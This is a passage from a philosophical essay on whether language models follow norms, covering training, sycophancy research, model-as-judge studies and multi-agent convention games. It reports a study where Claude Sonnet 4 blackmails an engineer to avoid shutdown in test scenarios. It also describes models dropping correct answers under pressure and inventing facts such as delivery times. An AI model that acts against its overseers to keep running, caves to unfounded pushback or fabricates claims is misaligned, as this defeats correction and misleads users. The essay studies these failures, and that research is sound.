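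A proof checker is an assessor in the loose sense that it gives verdicts. Mathematicians defer to those verdicts and look for a mistake in the proof when it rejects a step, but people defer to kitchen scales too. If a checker accepted a proof that 0 = 1, mathematicians would conclude that it had a bug and repair it, much as Kripke said that a calculator's designer determines what counts as a malfunction. Developers correct raters as well, but a rater, unlike a checker, can have an opinion about the rules and may persuade the developers that a guideline is wrong.

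It therefore seems better to treat checkers as instruments of the people who set the standard. A professor who writes a multiple-choice exam and grades it with a scanner has still assessed her students. Similarly, the people who chose the tests assess the model's programs, and a reward means that a program met their standard on the cases tested.

### What the training amounts to

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that models can learn the norms of a language from text alone. He is replying to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages, and then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with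 some sticks, because the octopus has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

Gubelmann points out that most people couldn't help with the bear either, but an octopus that had also listened to two experts on bear defense could give good advice without ever seeing a stick. Following Brandom, he holds that a community's norms give words their meaning. Speakers who observe those norms leave patterns in what they write, from which a model can infer the norms.

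Any set of patterns fits more than one norm, but children face this problem too, so it isn't an objection to models in particular. A more serious limit on the argument is that inferring a norm does not make anyone subject to it. An anthropologist can work out whom the members of a village may marry without being bound by their rules. Gubelmann does not claim otherwise, and he leaves open whether models understand what they say.

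Arai and Tsugawa give preference training a larger role. They think conversational models call for a consensus theory of truth, on which truth depends on the practices of a community of speakers. On their view, human feedback grounds the correctness of what a model says, and negative feedback is a kind of sanction, like the beatings in Brandom's example of the hut. They stress that little else connects a text-only model to the world. If someone replaced every "apples are red" in the training data with "apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-colored.

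Raters can approve of falsehoods. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that preference training rewards confidence over evidence, and gives the example of a model that tells a customer when a package will arrive although it has no access to the shipping records. His evidence, which includes a few exchanges from 2024, does not show how common this is now, and developers can tell raters to reward "I don't know". But even one case is a problem for a consensus theory, because the raters' approval does not affect when the package arrives. Brandom would also reject the theory, because he allows that everyone at the party could be wrong about the anchovies.

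The comparison with sanctions is not quite right either. The villagers beat a man because he has done something incorrect, whereas a rater says only that one reply is better than another. The rater picks one reply even when both are bad or both are correct, and in the second case the update tends to make a correct reply less likely.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that people use models within normative practices but that the models themselves do not take part. In their view, a reward is not a reason for the model, because the model does not understand it as one and cannot consider whether to accept it. They place any responsibility for what a model writes on the people who design, operate and use it. They present this as a reply to Gubelmann, whom they take to rely on preference training. But his main argument is about what models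 can learn from text, and it does not depend on preference training.

Floridi and colleagues are right about the reward. The training procedure changes the model's weights without giving the model anything to think about. But the smiles that trained Nora were not reasons for her either, so how a speaker was trained does not settle what the speaker can do. Floridi and colleagues separately claim that taking part requires conscious agency, but Brandom, whose account they invoke, did not make conscious agency a condition.

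### Training on reasons

Developers can put reasons into the training data, even though the update itself supplies none. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a difference. It used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. The researchers then trained versions of it on different kinds of example conversations.

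| Extra training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, but it also discusses its values and ethics | 3% |
| The same again, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| The model advises users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user, not the model, was tempted to break a rule or get around someone's oversight. This training set was also about 1/28 the size of the one in the row above.

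The researchers also ran an automated audit that looked for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the test didn't improve the audit results, and the model trained on giving advice did best. Reasons alone don't explain the difference, because the largest set of test-like scenarios also contained reasons. Training on advice wasn't enough by itself either. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, misbehavior in the original tests went back up to 19 percent. The model seems to have needed both good reasons and cases unlike the test.

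This is a practical version of Kripke's problem. The examples of good behavior fitted both "don't blackmail people" and "don't blackmail people in stories like these", and the audit suggests that the models had learned something closer to the narrower rule. Before any of this training, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though anyone who understood what is wrong with sabotage would know that the saboteur's name is irrelevant.

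The advice results are better evidence that the model learned a general rule. Sellars's Nora shows that she has the rule for "red" by correcting both her brother and herself. Similarly, a model trained to advise other people behaved better when it was tempted itself. The skeptic could still describe some deviant rule that fits all the results. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, but they suggest that the model may form a clearer picture of Claude's character and then act in keeping with it. Whatever the explanation, training the model to give reasons changed what it did in situations that the training had not covered.

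But the experiments count how often a model misbehaves, and a lower count means only that the model accords with the rule more often. A bank clerk who has never stolen and one who stole last week are bound by the same rule. For the second clerk, being bound means that other people can hold the theft against him and he owes them an answer.

The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and then asked them about their values, sometimes with "what do you think" and sometimes with "what does Claude think". The answers differed, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. This finding bears more directly on whether a model treats a standard as its own, because a model that only attributes a commitment to Claude has not accepted that the commitment applies to itself. The tests also don't challenge a model to explain its inconsistency, as people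 would quickly do with each other. If a friend had talked the café owner out of fiddling her accounts and then fiddled his own, she would remind him of what he had told her and ask him to explain himself.

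## Users: what happens when a model's claim is challenged

A user, unlike a rater, can ask a model to explain itself, and the model can answer. Brandom's rules suggest four tests: whether the model gives a reason when asked, keeps its claim when an objection is unsupported, withdraws the claim when it cannot answer an objection, and then stops relying on anything that depended on that claim.

Suppose Omar is planning a bakery. He tells a model that he expects to sell 120 loaves a day and earn $3 on each after ingredients, and that rent and wages will cost $9,000 a month. He asks how much he will make. The table shows the conversation scored as Leo and Ruth scored Maya, with a star beside each claim the model is entitled to.

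| What happens | Omar's score for the model |
|---|---|
| The model says that the bakery will make a profit of $1,800 a month. | profit of $1,800 ★<br>profits cover a $1,500 loan payment ★ |
| Omar asks why. The model shows its working: 30 days × 120 loaves × $3, less $9,000. | profit of $1,800 ★<br>profits cover a $1,500 loan payment ★<br>open 30 days a month ★ |
| Omar says he doesn't think that's right. The model checks the sum and keeps its answer. | no change |
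| Omar mentions that the bakery will close two days a week. | profit of $1,800<br>profits cover a $1,500 loan payment<br>open 30 days a month |
| The model takes back its answer and says that the bakery, open about 22 days, will lose $1,080 a month. | loss of $1,080 ★<br>open about 22 days a month ★ |
| Omar asks for a letter to his bank. The model writes that profits will cover the $1,500 payment. | loss of $1,080<br>open about 22 days a month ★<br>profits cover a $1,500 loan payment |

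The model does well until the letter. It was right to keep its answer when Omar merely sounded doubtful, and right to withdraw it when he mentioned the closing days. Withdrawing the claim about profit also withdrew the claim about loan payments, which depended on it. The letter commits the model to the loan payments again. This conflicts with the claim that the bakery loses money, since there would be no profits to make the payments from, so the model is now entitled to neither claim. This conversation is invented, but researchers have measured how often real models behave in each of these ways.

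### Giving reasons

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 2,310 challenges to each of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The challenges ranged from "That's baseless" to "You're not qualified to advise on this." Another model classified the 32,340 replies. About 56 percent of them offered some reasoning, and 12 percent named a source. The low rate of naming sources counts less against the models because they had no search tool.

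When users challenged advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source in 28 percent of replies overall and 57 percent of those about health. Telling a user to ask a doctor may be excellent advice, but unlike reading out the label on Maya's carton, it leaves the model's own claim undefended, since the doctor hasn't said anything yet.

Omar would also have to be careful about apologies. A third of the replies contained one, and 59 percent of those replies still kept the original claim. A user who reads "You're right, I apologize" might reasonably cross the claim off the score and then find the model repeating it in the next sentence. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a similar problem in five languages, where agreeable phrasing hides models' disagreement with false statements. In its study of 300 people, the wording of a correction was related to how well it corrected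 their beliefs.

### Keeping a claim under pressure

Later research has followed the pattern of FlipFlop, a 2023 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues. When asked "Are you sure?", models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time, which lowered their accuracy by 17 percent on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several early studies, models dropped between 10 and 80 percent of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

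More recent models vary just as much, but the best are far steadier. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, models kept their claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent and dropped it without a replacement in 15 percent. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim 0.8 percent of the time, while a small DeepSeek model did so 40 percent of the time. About 96 percent of first answers to factual questions were correct, so few challenges to those answers had merit.

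But a model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" is sometimes correcting a mistake. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong, in the same words. With replies limited to 96 tokens, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, gave up 8 percent of its right answers and corrected 12 percent of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave up 14 percent of its right answers and corrected 43 percent of its wrong ones.

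If a is the share of answers that were right at first, k the share of those that the model gives up, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. The challenge helps whenever a is below c/(c + k), which here is 76 percent. The gain shrinks as a rises, because more of the challenged answers were already right.

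Each question had four options, so a model that always switched at random from a wrong answer would pick the right one a third of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected 43 percent of its wrong answers, which suggests that it was checking its work, as a careful person might when someone sounds doubtful. It also abandoned some right answers, including 11 percent of those to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90 percent.

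Lee also altered the model's internal activity to try to stop it from giving in. One such change made the model less likely to revise its answers, whether right or wrong. When the model had no room to reason, the change cut the share of right answers it gave up from 6 percent to zero, but also cut corrections from 14 percent to 1.5 percent.

Users often go further and propose their own answer. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared how ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, responded to right and wrong proposals. The table shows seven of the models.

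| Model | Gives up a right answer for a wrong suggestion | Gives up a wrong answer for the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

SmolLM3-3B agreed with everything, so its agreement told the user nothing. GPT-4o was much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and since the user gave no argument for either, it must have relied on what it could work out about the question. (SmolLM3-3B and Gemma3-4B had to answer with a single letter, which gave them no chance to work anything out.)

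*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the objection and the proposed answer separately. In the small, older models that Tran used, a supplied answer, right or wrong, often replaced the model's own, but asking again almost never fixed a mistake. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked a second time, further asking fixed two, a new conversation fixed none, and supplying the right answer fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. Lee's models did better after a bare challenge, probably because they had options to choose from and room to reason, while Tran asked for brief answers to open questions.

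Sticking to an answer is also weak evidence that a model stands by it, because Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers even in the new conversations, which contained no earlier claim for it to stand by.

### Taking it back, along with what rested on it

DeVilling gives a transcript from 2024 in which a model tells a user that it is 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user points out that the model has no access to the current time, it apologizes and withdraws the claim. That was the proper response to a good objection, though the model should never have made the claim. Models are less likely to correct themselves unprompted. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that they sometimes retracted their own wrong answers but usually did not, even when they had the knowledge to do so.

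A model can accept a user's correction without fully applying it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps with a memo for "tomorrow's review" and assumes the review is a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the memo still presents the failure as a learning experience.

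Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks like this. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5 percent of the time but revised their work only 86.4 percent of the time. In writing tasks, they revised more often than they acknowledged. In a small follow-up, the researchers told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again. This raised the success rate from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and the grader found no remaining trace of the old assumption. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

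Omar's letter is a harder case, because he corrected the opening days and the model had to infer what else the correction affected. *Belief Revision* (2024) introduced an early test of this ability, based on a task from psychology. Suppose Ana works late if the shop is busy, and the shop is busy, so we conclude that she will work late. Then someone adds that she works late only if her babysitter can stay, and we can no longer be sure that she will.

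In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) changed one premise at a time and asked very small models whether their conclusion still held. Among cases it had first answered correctly, Qwen3-4B kept its old answer 60 percent of the time when the right answer changed. Phi-4-mini did so 20 percent of the time. Each model saw only 20 cases, so these rates are rough, and the kinds of mistake are more informative. Another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got every case right when the change added a premise supporting the claim, and every case wrong when it removed a supporting premise or added a fact that defeated the claim.

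Stronger models fail on much harder versions of the task. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 warehouse slots, and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, though nine of Opus's replies reached the length limit. Both got all 40 right when the researchers gave them the final state directly. Most people would also need to take notes to follow such a log. On more ordinary problems, in which a user revised the constraints on a purchase or a schedule, four reasoning models each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. A strong model of late 2026 would probably get Omar's letter right.

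Guo and colleagues also examined the internal states of two older models that had answered with an outdated value. A simple statistical test could usually recover the current value from those states, so the models still held the update but failed to use it.

### Staying consistent over a long conversation

Models keep to a single rule fairly well. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) set a constraint at the start of a conversation, changed the subject for several turns, and then checked whether the models still applied it. On average, they applied it 90.9 percent of the time at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12, and one unstable model accounted for many of the failures.

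Models do far worse as the number of claims grows. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), six models each played out stories from 100 films, and every new scene added something that a later scene could contradict. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42 percent of its stories were still free of contradictions after 20 turns. Only 3.5 percent of all 600 stories lasted 100 turns without a contradiction. This test is more relevant to scorekeeping, because a speaker's score also grows with each thing she says.

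Even so, models have some tendency to agree with themselves. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones even when nobody asks for consistency. In all 22 models tested, removing a single pattern of internal activity removed the effect. But a model that agrees with a wrong answer repeats the mistake. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) found that mistakes carried forward when models had to build on their own earlier answers, and that the models got at most 1.5 percent of the chains of questions entirely right.

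### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The British philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining" are absurd to assert, although they could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts something vouches for believing it, and the second half of the sentence takes this back. Moore's paradox is therefore a way to test whether language models treat assertion as governed by a norm.

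Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. They turned each of 200 statements into three sentences: one like Moore's ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), an ordinary one and a contradiction. The models generally ranked the Moore sentence between the other two, as people do, and rewording it made little difference.

When the situation was changed so that a speaker named Robin was reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, and so not asserting it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points among models that reasoned before answering. For ordinary sentences it rose by 6. The models evidently distinguish between asserting a sentence and reading one aloud.

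Next, the researchers described 12 situations and asked the models what Robin would probably say in each. One was like the case of a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection reports but still can't believe it is safe. The models expected her to say it isn't safe, which fits the norm "assert only what you believe." Under a norm that requires good evidence instead, she could say it is safe and add that she doesn't believe it.

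The researchers also reversed the question, giving the models Robin's sentence and asking which situation she was in. When Robin said "*p*, but I don't believe *p*," most models considered it possible that she was in a situation like the skywalk one, even though they had predicted that she would never say this there. Among models that reasoned before answering, this mismatch occurred in 27 to 58 percent of the situations where they had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

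That conclusion is a little too strong. If someone said, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it," a listener who hadn't expected the remark could still naturally guess her situation, and the researchers did not ask people these paired questions. Recalling a rule is also a legitimate way to apply it, as Sellars's Smith does when he reasons about what he may say. A more important limitation is that every question was about Robin. The models applied a norm of belief to someone else's assertions, which leaves open whether they hold their own assertions to any norm.

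### One answer from Claude

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad scored a model's own claims by Brandom's rules. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and it favored regulation over a ban. Muhammad took it to be committed to adults' freedom to choose their relationships, and to the claims that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort" and that the risks are real. Its conclusion that a ban would be disproportionate rested on these commitments.

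He then asked Claude to reconsider its conclusion in terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious harms but kept its conclusion, pointing out that governments regulate social media rather than ban it. Muhammad objects that if companies are exploiting lonely people, the appeal to free choice needs further defense, which Claude did not give.

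Finally, he told Claude to suppose that long-term studies showed that companions made users more withdrawn and harmed their mental health. Claude agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how to revise a view but did not quite revise its own.

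This seems harsh. Muhammad had only stipulated the finding, so a careful speaker might well discuss only what would follow if it were true. Companions could also comfort people and still be bad for them, as whisky can. A single conversation cannot show how often Claude responds this way, and if Muhammad had asked again, he might have got a flat retraction.

Muhammad expects the objection that people hedge in the same way. He replies that others can later remind a person of what she said and hold her to any revision. He thinks nothing similar binds Claude, and that readers supply most of the continuity between its answers. How far a user can hold a model to what it said depends partly on what record survives.

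### When the conversation ends

During a conversation, a model works from the text so far, or as much of it as fits in its context window, so Omar can quote an earlier claim and ask about it. The conversation does not change the model's weights. If the text isn't saved and Omar comes back a week later to complain that the model promised him a profit, the model has no record to check his complaint against.

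Memory features carry some information over, but a summary can omit information that matters for the score. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5 percent of the summaries they examined presented an open question as settled. Working from summaries instead of the full history raised the models' success rate from 43.2 to 48.7 percent, but left more traces of assumptions that the user had corrected.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two memory tools, Mem0 and Zep, keep facts up to date but do not explicitly record which conclusions rest on which facts. A note that Omar can afford the loan could therefore remain unchanged after his opening days are corrected. Some memory research also focuses more on the user's score than the model's. *BeliefShift* (2026), for instance, tests how well models track changes in users' beliefs across sessions.

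He and colleagues built something close to Brandom's score in software. A language model translates each remark into entries that record who said what, what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. When someone withdraws a premise, a separate program finds everything that depended on it. The researchers tested this on long lists in which later entries replaced more than a third of the facts. Across five models, accuracy on simple questions rose from a range of 46–95 percent to 94–98 percent. *Weaver* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a conclusion survives the loss of one support if another is enough on its own.

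In these designs a separate system does much of the record-keeping, but people also rely on diaries and minutes. People who forget a promise are still bound by it, and others can remind them. With a model, it is less clear who or what others would be reminding.

### Broken commitments, or none

One way to read all these failures is that the models never had any commitments. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that a model's outputs lead people to keep score although the model itself keeps none. On this view, a model that gives in to "Are you sure?" had no commitment to abandon. It only produced the kind of text that often follows a question, and then the kind that often follows an expression of doubt.

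The other reading is that the models had commitments and broke them. People also give in to pressure, contradict themselves, and carry on with plans after the reasons for them have gone. On Brandom's account, this does not release them from their commitments, just as the drunken recruit who took the shilling was a deserter if he went home the next morning.

The failures alone can't show which reading is right. Calling a failure a broken commitment assumes that there was a commitment, and a thing can fail without having made one, as a clock does when it shows the wrong time.

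The pattern of failures is more helpful. In Nee and colleagues' test, nobody could hold SmolLM3-3B to anything, because it gave up every answer as soon as someone suggested another. GPT-5.2 usually kept its claims, so its rare reversals look more like lapses. Suppose Omar pointed out the mistake in the letter, and the model corrected it and then found the same mistake in his business plan. He would have as much reason to call the mistake a slip as he would if a human bookkeeper had made and corrected it. Someone who holds the first reading could reply that the model had only become better at producing what a bookkeeper would write, and more tests of the same kind might not change their mind.

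## Models assessing models

Jones, unlike a pocket calculator, judges whether other people can add. Language models now judge a great deal of work too, much of it produced by other models. Whether this makes them more like Jones depends on whose standard they apply and who can overrule them.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had models write more than 410,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a manager who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, saying that moving to the cloud will definitely save her company 50 percent on IT costs.

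During training, a model can grade replies to such requests against written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model first writes a reply to the manager. The developers then give it a principle, such as a requirement to be honest, and prompt it to criticize and rewrite the reply. They train the model on the rewritten replies. Later, a model picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle, and these picks replace a human rater's choices in preference training. The company writes the principles and can discard any verdict it disagrees with.

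In an evaluation, the tester gives a judge model the manager's request, one or two replies and often a rubric. The judge returns a score or names the better reply, and these verdicts usually go into a report. The tester chose the rubric and the judge, and can throw out a bad verdict, but only if they notice it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state whether they checked an automated grader against people, against another automated grader, or not at all.

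Several models can also each write a paragraph for the manager and point out faults in the others' paragraphs. One model might object that nobody has seen the company's costs, and the model that wrote the paragraph might change "will save" to "could save" or defend the original. After a round or two, the models vote or a separate judge chooses. This is the closest of these arrangements to the party with the soup, because a model can answer a challenge. But whoever built the system decided what counts as a good answer and how the vote works, and the manager can ignore the winning paragraph.

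### Applying a written principle

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Zhang and colleagues gave the whole of a 2025 version to three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked them whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it. Each judge reasoned about possible violations before answering "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

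Any two of the three judges agreed about 70 percent of the time. The three scored only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that judges giving the same mix of verdicts at random would have agreed nearly half the time. Much of the disagreement was about what the principles meant. For instance, one judge might think "will definitely save 50 percent" in the manager's paragraph breaks a rule against lying, while another might think the model is only drafting words that the manager is responsible for.

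The results also depend on how the judges' verdicts are combined. A majority of the judges found fault with all five models' replies in 9.7 percent of the cases where those replies differed most. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4 percent.

This is the regress of interpretations again, because the judges would also have to interpret any rubric that told them how to read the Spec. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) gives an example from a handwritten university exam. On two multiple-choice questions, several students crossed out one answer and selected another. The grader, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes counted the first choice and sometimes the second, and the study concluded that the rubric files could not constrain this. An instruction to ignore crossed-out answers would probably help, but the grader would still have to tell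 a crossing-out from a stray pen mark. Human graders hardly need the instruction, because they have sat exams themselves and know that a student who crosses out an answer has withdrawn it.

OpenAI accepts that the text of its Model Spec does not settle every case. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law for situations nobody foresaw. The Spec therefore includes worked examples. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply helps with the plan, and the bad one starts with ethical questions. A judge would still have to decide whether a payday lender is enough like a tobacco company for the example to apply.

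The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more openly on judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, without losing sight of what people intend or resisting their oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. OpenAI extends this advice to its own instructions, including those in the Spec, so a model has to read the advice itself in the same way.

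In one of the new examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model can see an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or add the note without asking. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Harder examples might well be more useful, but no number of them would remove the need for judgment.

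In practice, the regress stops with people. A broad group of OpenAI staff approves changes to the Spec, and the company tests whether models interpret it as intended. When a model's behavior doesn't match the Spec, OpenAI decides which of the two was wrong and changes it. It may sometimes change the Spec, as a legislature might amend a law after an unexpected ruling.

### Agreement with people, and with oneself

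According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early studies of model judges reported high agreement with people but also found that the judges favored longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) suggests that some of the remaining disagreement between models and people comes from the people. The study tested 171 configurations of model graders on two computer science exams. On the machine learning exam, one model grader's errors tended to be larger where the human graders disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.57. The computer vision exam did not show this pattern, and the correlation comes from only 18 data points, so the true correlation could easily be much weaker or stronger.

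Still, the pattern would make sense. If two professors give the same answer 4 and 9 marks, a model that gives it 9 is 2.5 marks from their average. This counts as an error even though the model agrees exactly with one of them.

A judge's preference for its own work is harder to excuse. It is not enough to count how often a judge picks its own answer, because that answer may really be better. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares judges on the same family of models:

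self-preference = win rate under the family's own judge − average win rate under the other judges

If Qwen models won 60 percent of their contests under a Qwen judge and 55 percent under the others, Qwen's self-preference would be 5 points. The actual biases in this study were small, and Qwen models' win rate was 2.78 points lower under the Qwen judge than under the other judges.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more consistent bias on medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken this preference. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8 percent, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. *Who Judges Matters* also cites research in which judges favored answers from other models that behave like them.

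A judge with this bias behaves rather like Kripke's teacher, who calls an answer right because he would give it himself. Other people can disagree with the teacher, just as the outside judges in the medical study could disagree with the judge they were checking. But if the outside judges had shared its inclinations, they would not have noticed anything wrong.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

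Models can also reach agreement without being told what to agree on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) set up groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model, and paired them at random. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see how its last five encounters had gone, but the prompt never mentioned a group.

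The whole group still ended up using a single letter. With three of the four models, this took at most about 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When a Llama 3.1 agent could choose only Q or M, it chose M 50.8 percent of the time on its first turn. By its third turn, it chose M 56.3 percent of the time, because it treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Small differences like this made the group more likely to adopt M as its convention.

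The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter from the one the group had settled on. Controlled experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25 percent can overturn a convention. In one case with Llama 3, 2 percent was enough, which is one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it could take 67 percent. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

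The lost points look like a sanction, but unlike the beatings at the hut in Brandom's example, they don't mark either agent as the one that got it wrong. When an agent that keeps to the group's letter meets a committed deviant, both lose 50 points for the mismatch. Agents also can't tell a partner that it chose the wrong letter, or refuse to play with it again.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies the game on large networks using policies taken from four models, which avoids running a language model for every move. Each policy gives the probability of choosing each of two words after a particular history, so a table of numbers can play the game. This shows that a group can settle on a convention without any member treating another's choice as a mistake. A table could presumably replace human players too, so the result doesn't mean that models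 are incapable of more.

### Several copies of the morning paper

The agents may also have learned beforehand how such games usually go. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating the same choice after a match is best. They were worse at predicting what would happen to the group, though many did so correctly. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents might just be reproducing what they had learned from published research.

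Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that if every pair had stuck to its first match, different pairs would have stuck to different letters, and the group would never have agreed. When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. Agents also changed letters because of a few stubborn partners, which they should not have done if they were reciting a known ending. This is a good reply to the charge that the models had memorized the result, although a model could still have learned from its training text how to adapt to a partner.

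Another way to deal with the problem is to use agents that were never trained on human text. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (June 2026) trained two small agents from scratch on a cooperative task. Each agent could see only its own state but needed to know the other's, and the two could communicate only with a vocabulary of seven tokens over ten steps. They developed signals that mainly carried the sender's own state. Wu and Xiao also designed the environment to echo messages back, and the agents learned on their own to detect when an echo differed from the message they had intended to send.

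This is a simple form of self-checking that the agents could not have copied from human text. But an agent can use the echo only to detect that a signal was garbled, not to check whether it was the right signal to use. When Nora corrects herself about the plum, she has found a fault in her use of a word.

Even if the agents had not memorized anything, their agreement might provide little independent confirmation. The 24 agents in the letter game were copies of one model, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A person who gets the same answer from three of them may be like Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that the first one was right.

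Suppose that each of three judges is wrong 10 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same case is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the second and third judges have added nothing. Real judges are probably somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues' three judges disagreed too often to be copies of one another, but they might still have shared some of their mistakes in the cases where they agreed.

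The obvious reply is that human agreement also rests on shared training. Ten people who get the same length for a table were all taught to measure, and Nora calls tomatoes red because her parents trained her to. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students were more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. If shared training made agreement worthless, no human community could follow rules either. On the practice views, people come to agree through shared training.

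That reply answers the general objection, but not a narrower version of it. People with the same training can still look at different things. Everyone at the party knew what "vegetarian" meant, and Ruth could correct the others because she also knew what was in the sauce. If everyone had been a copy of Leo with the same memories, nobody would have thought of the anchovies. But if one copy had read the bottle, it could have told the rest.

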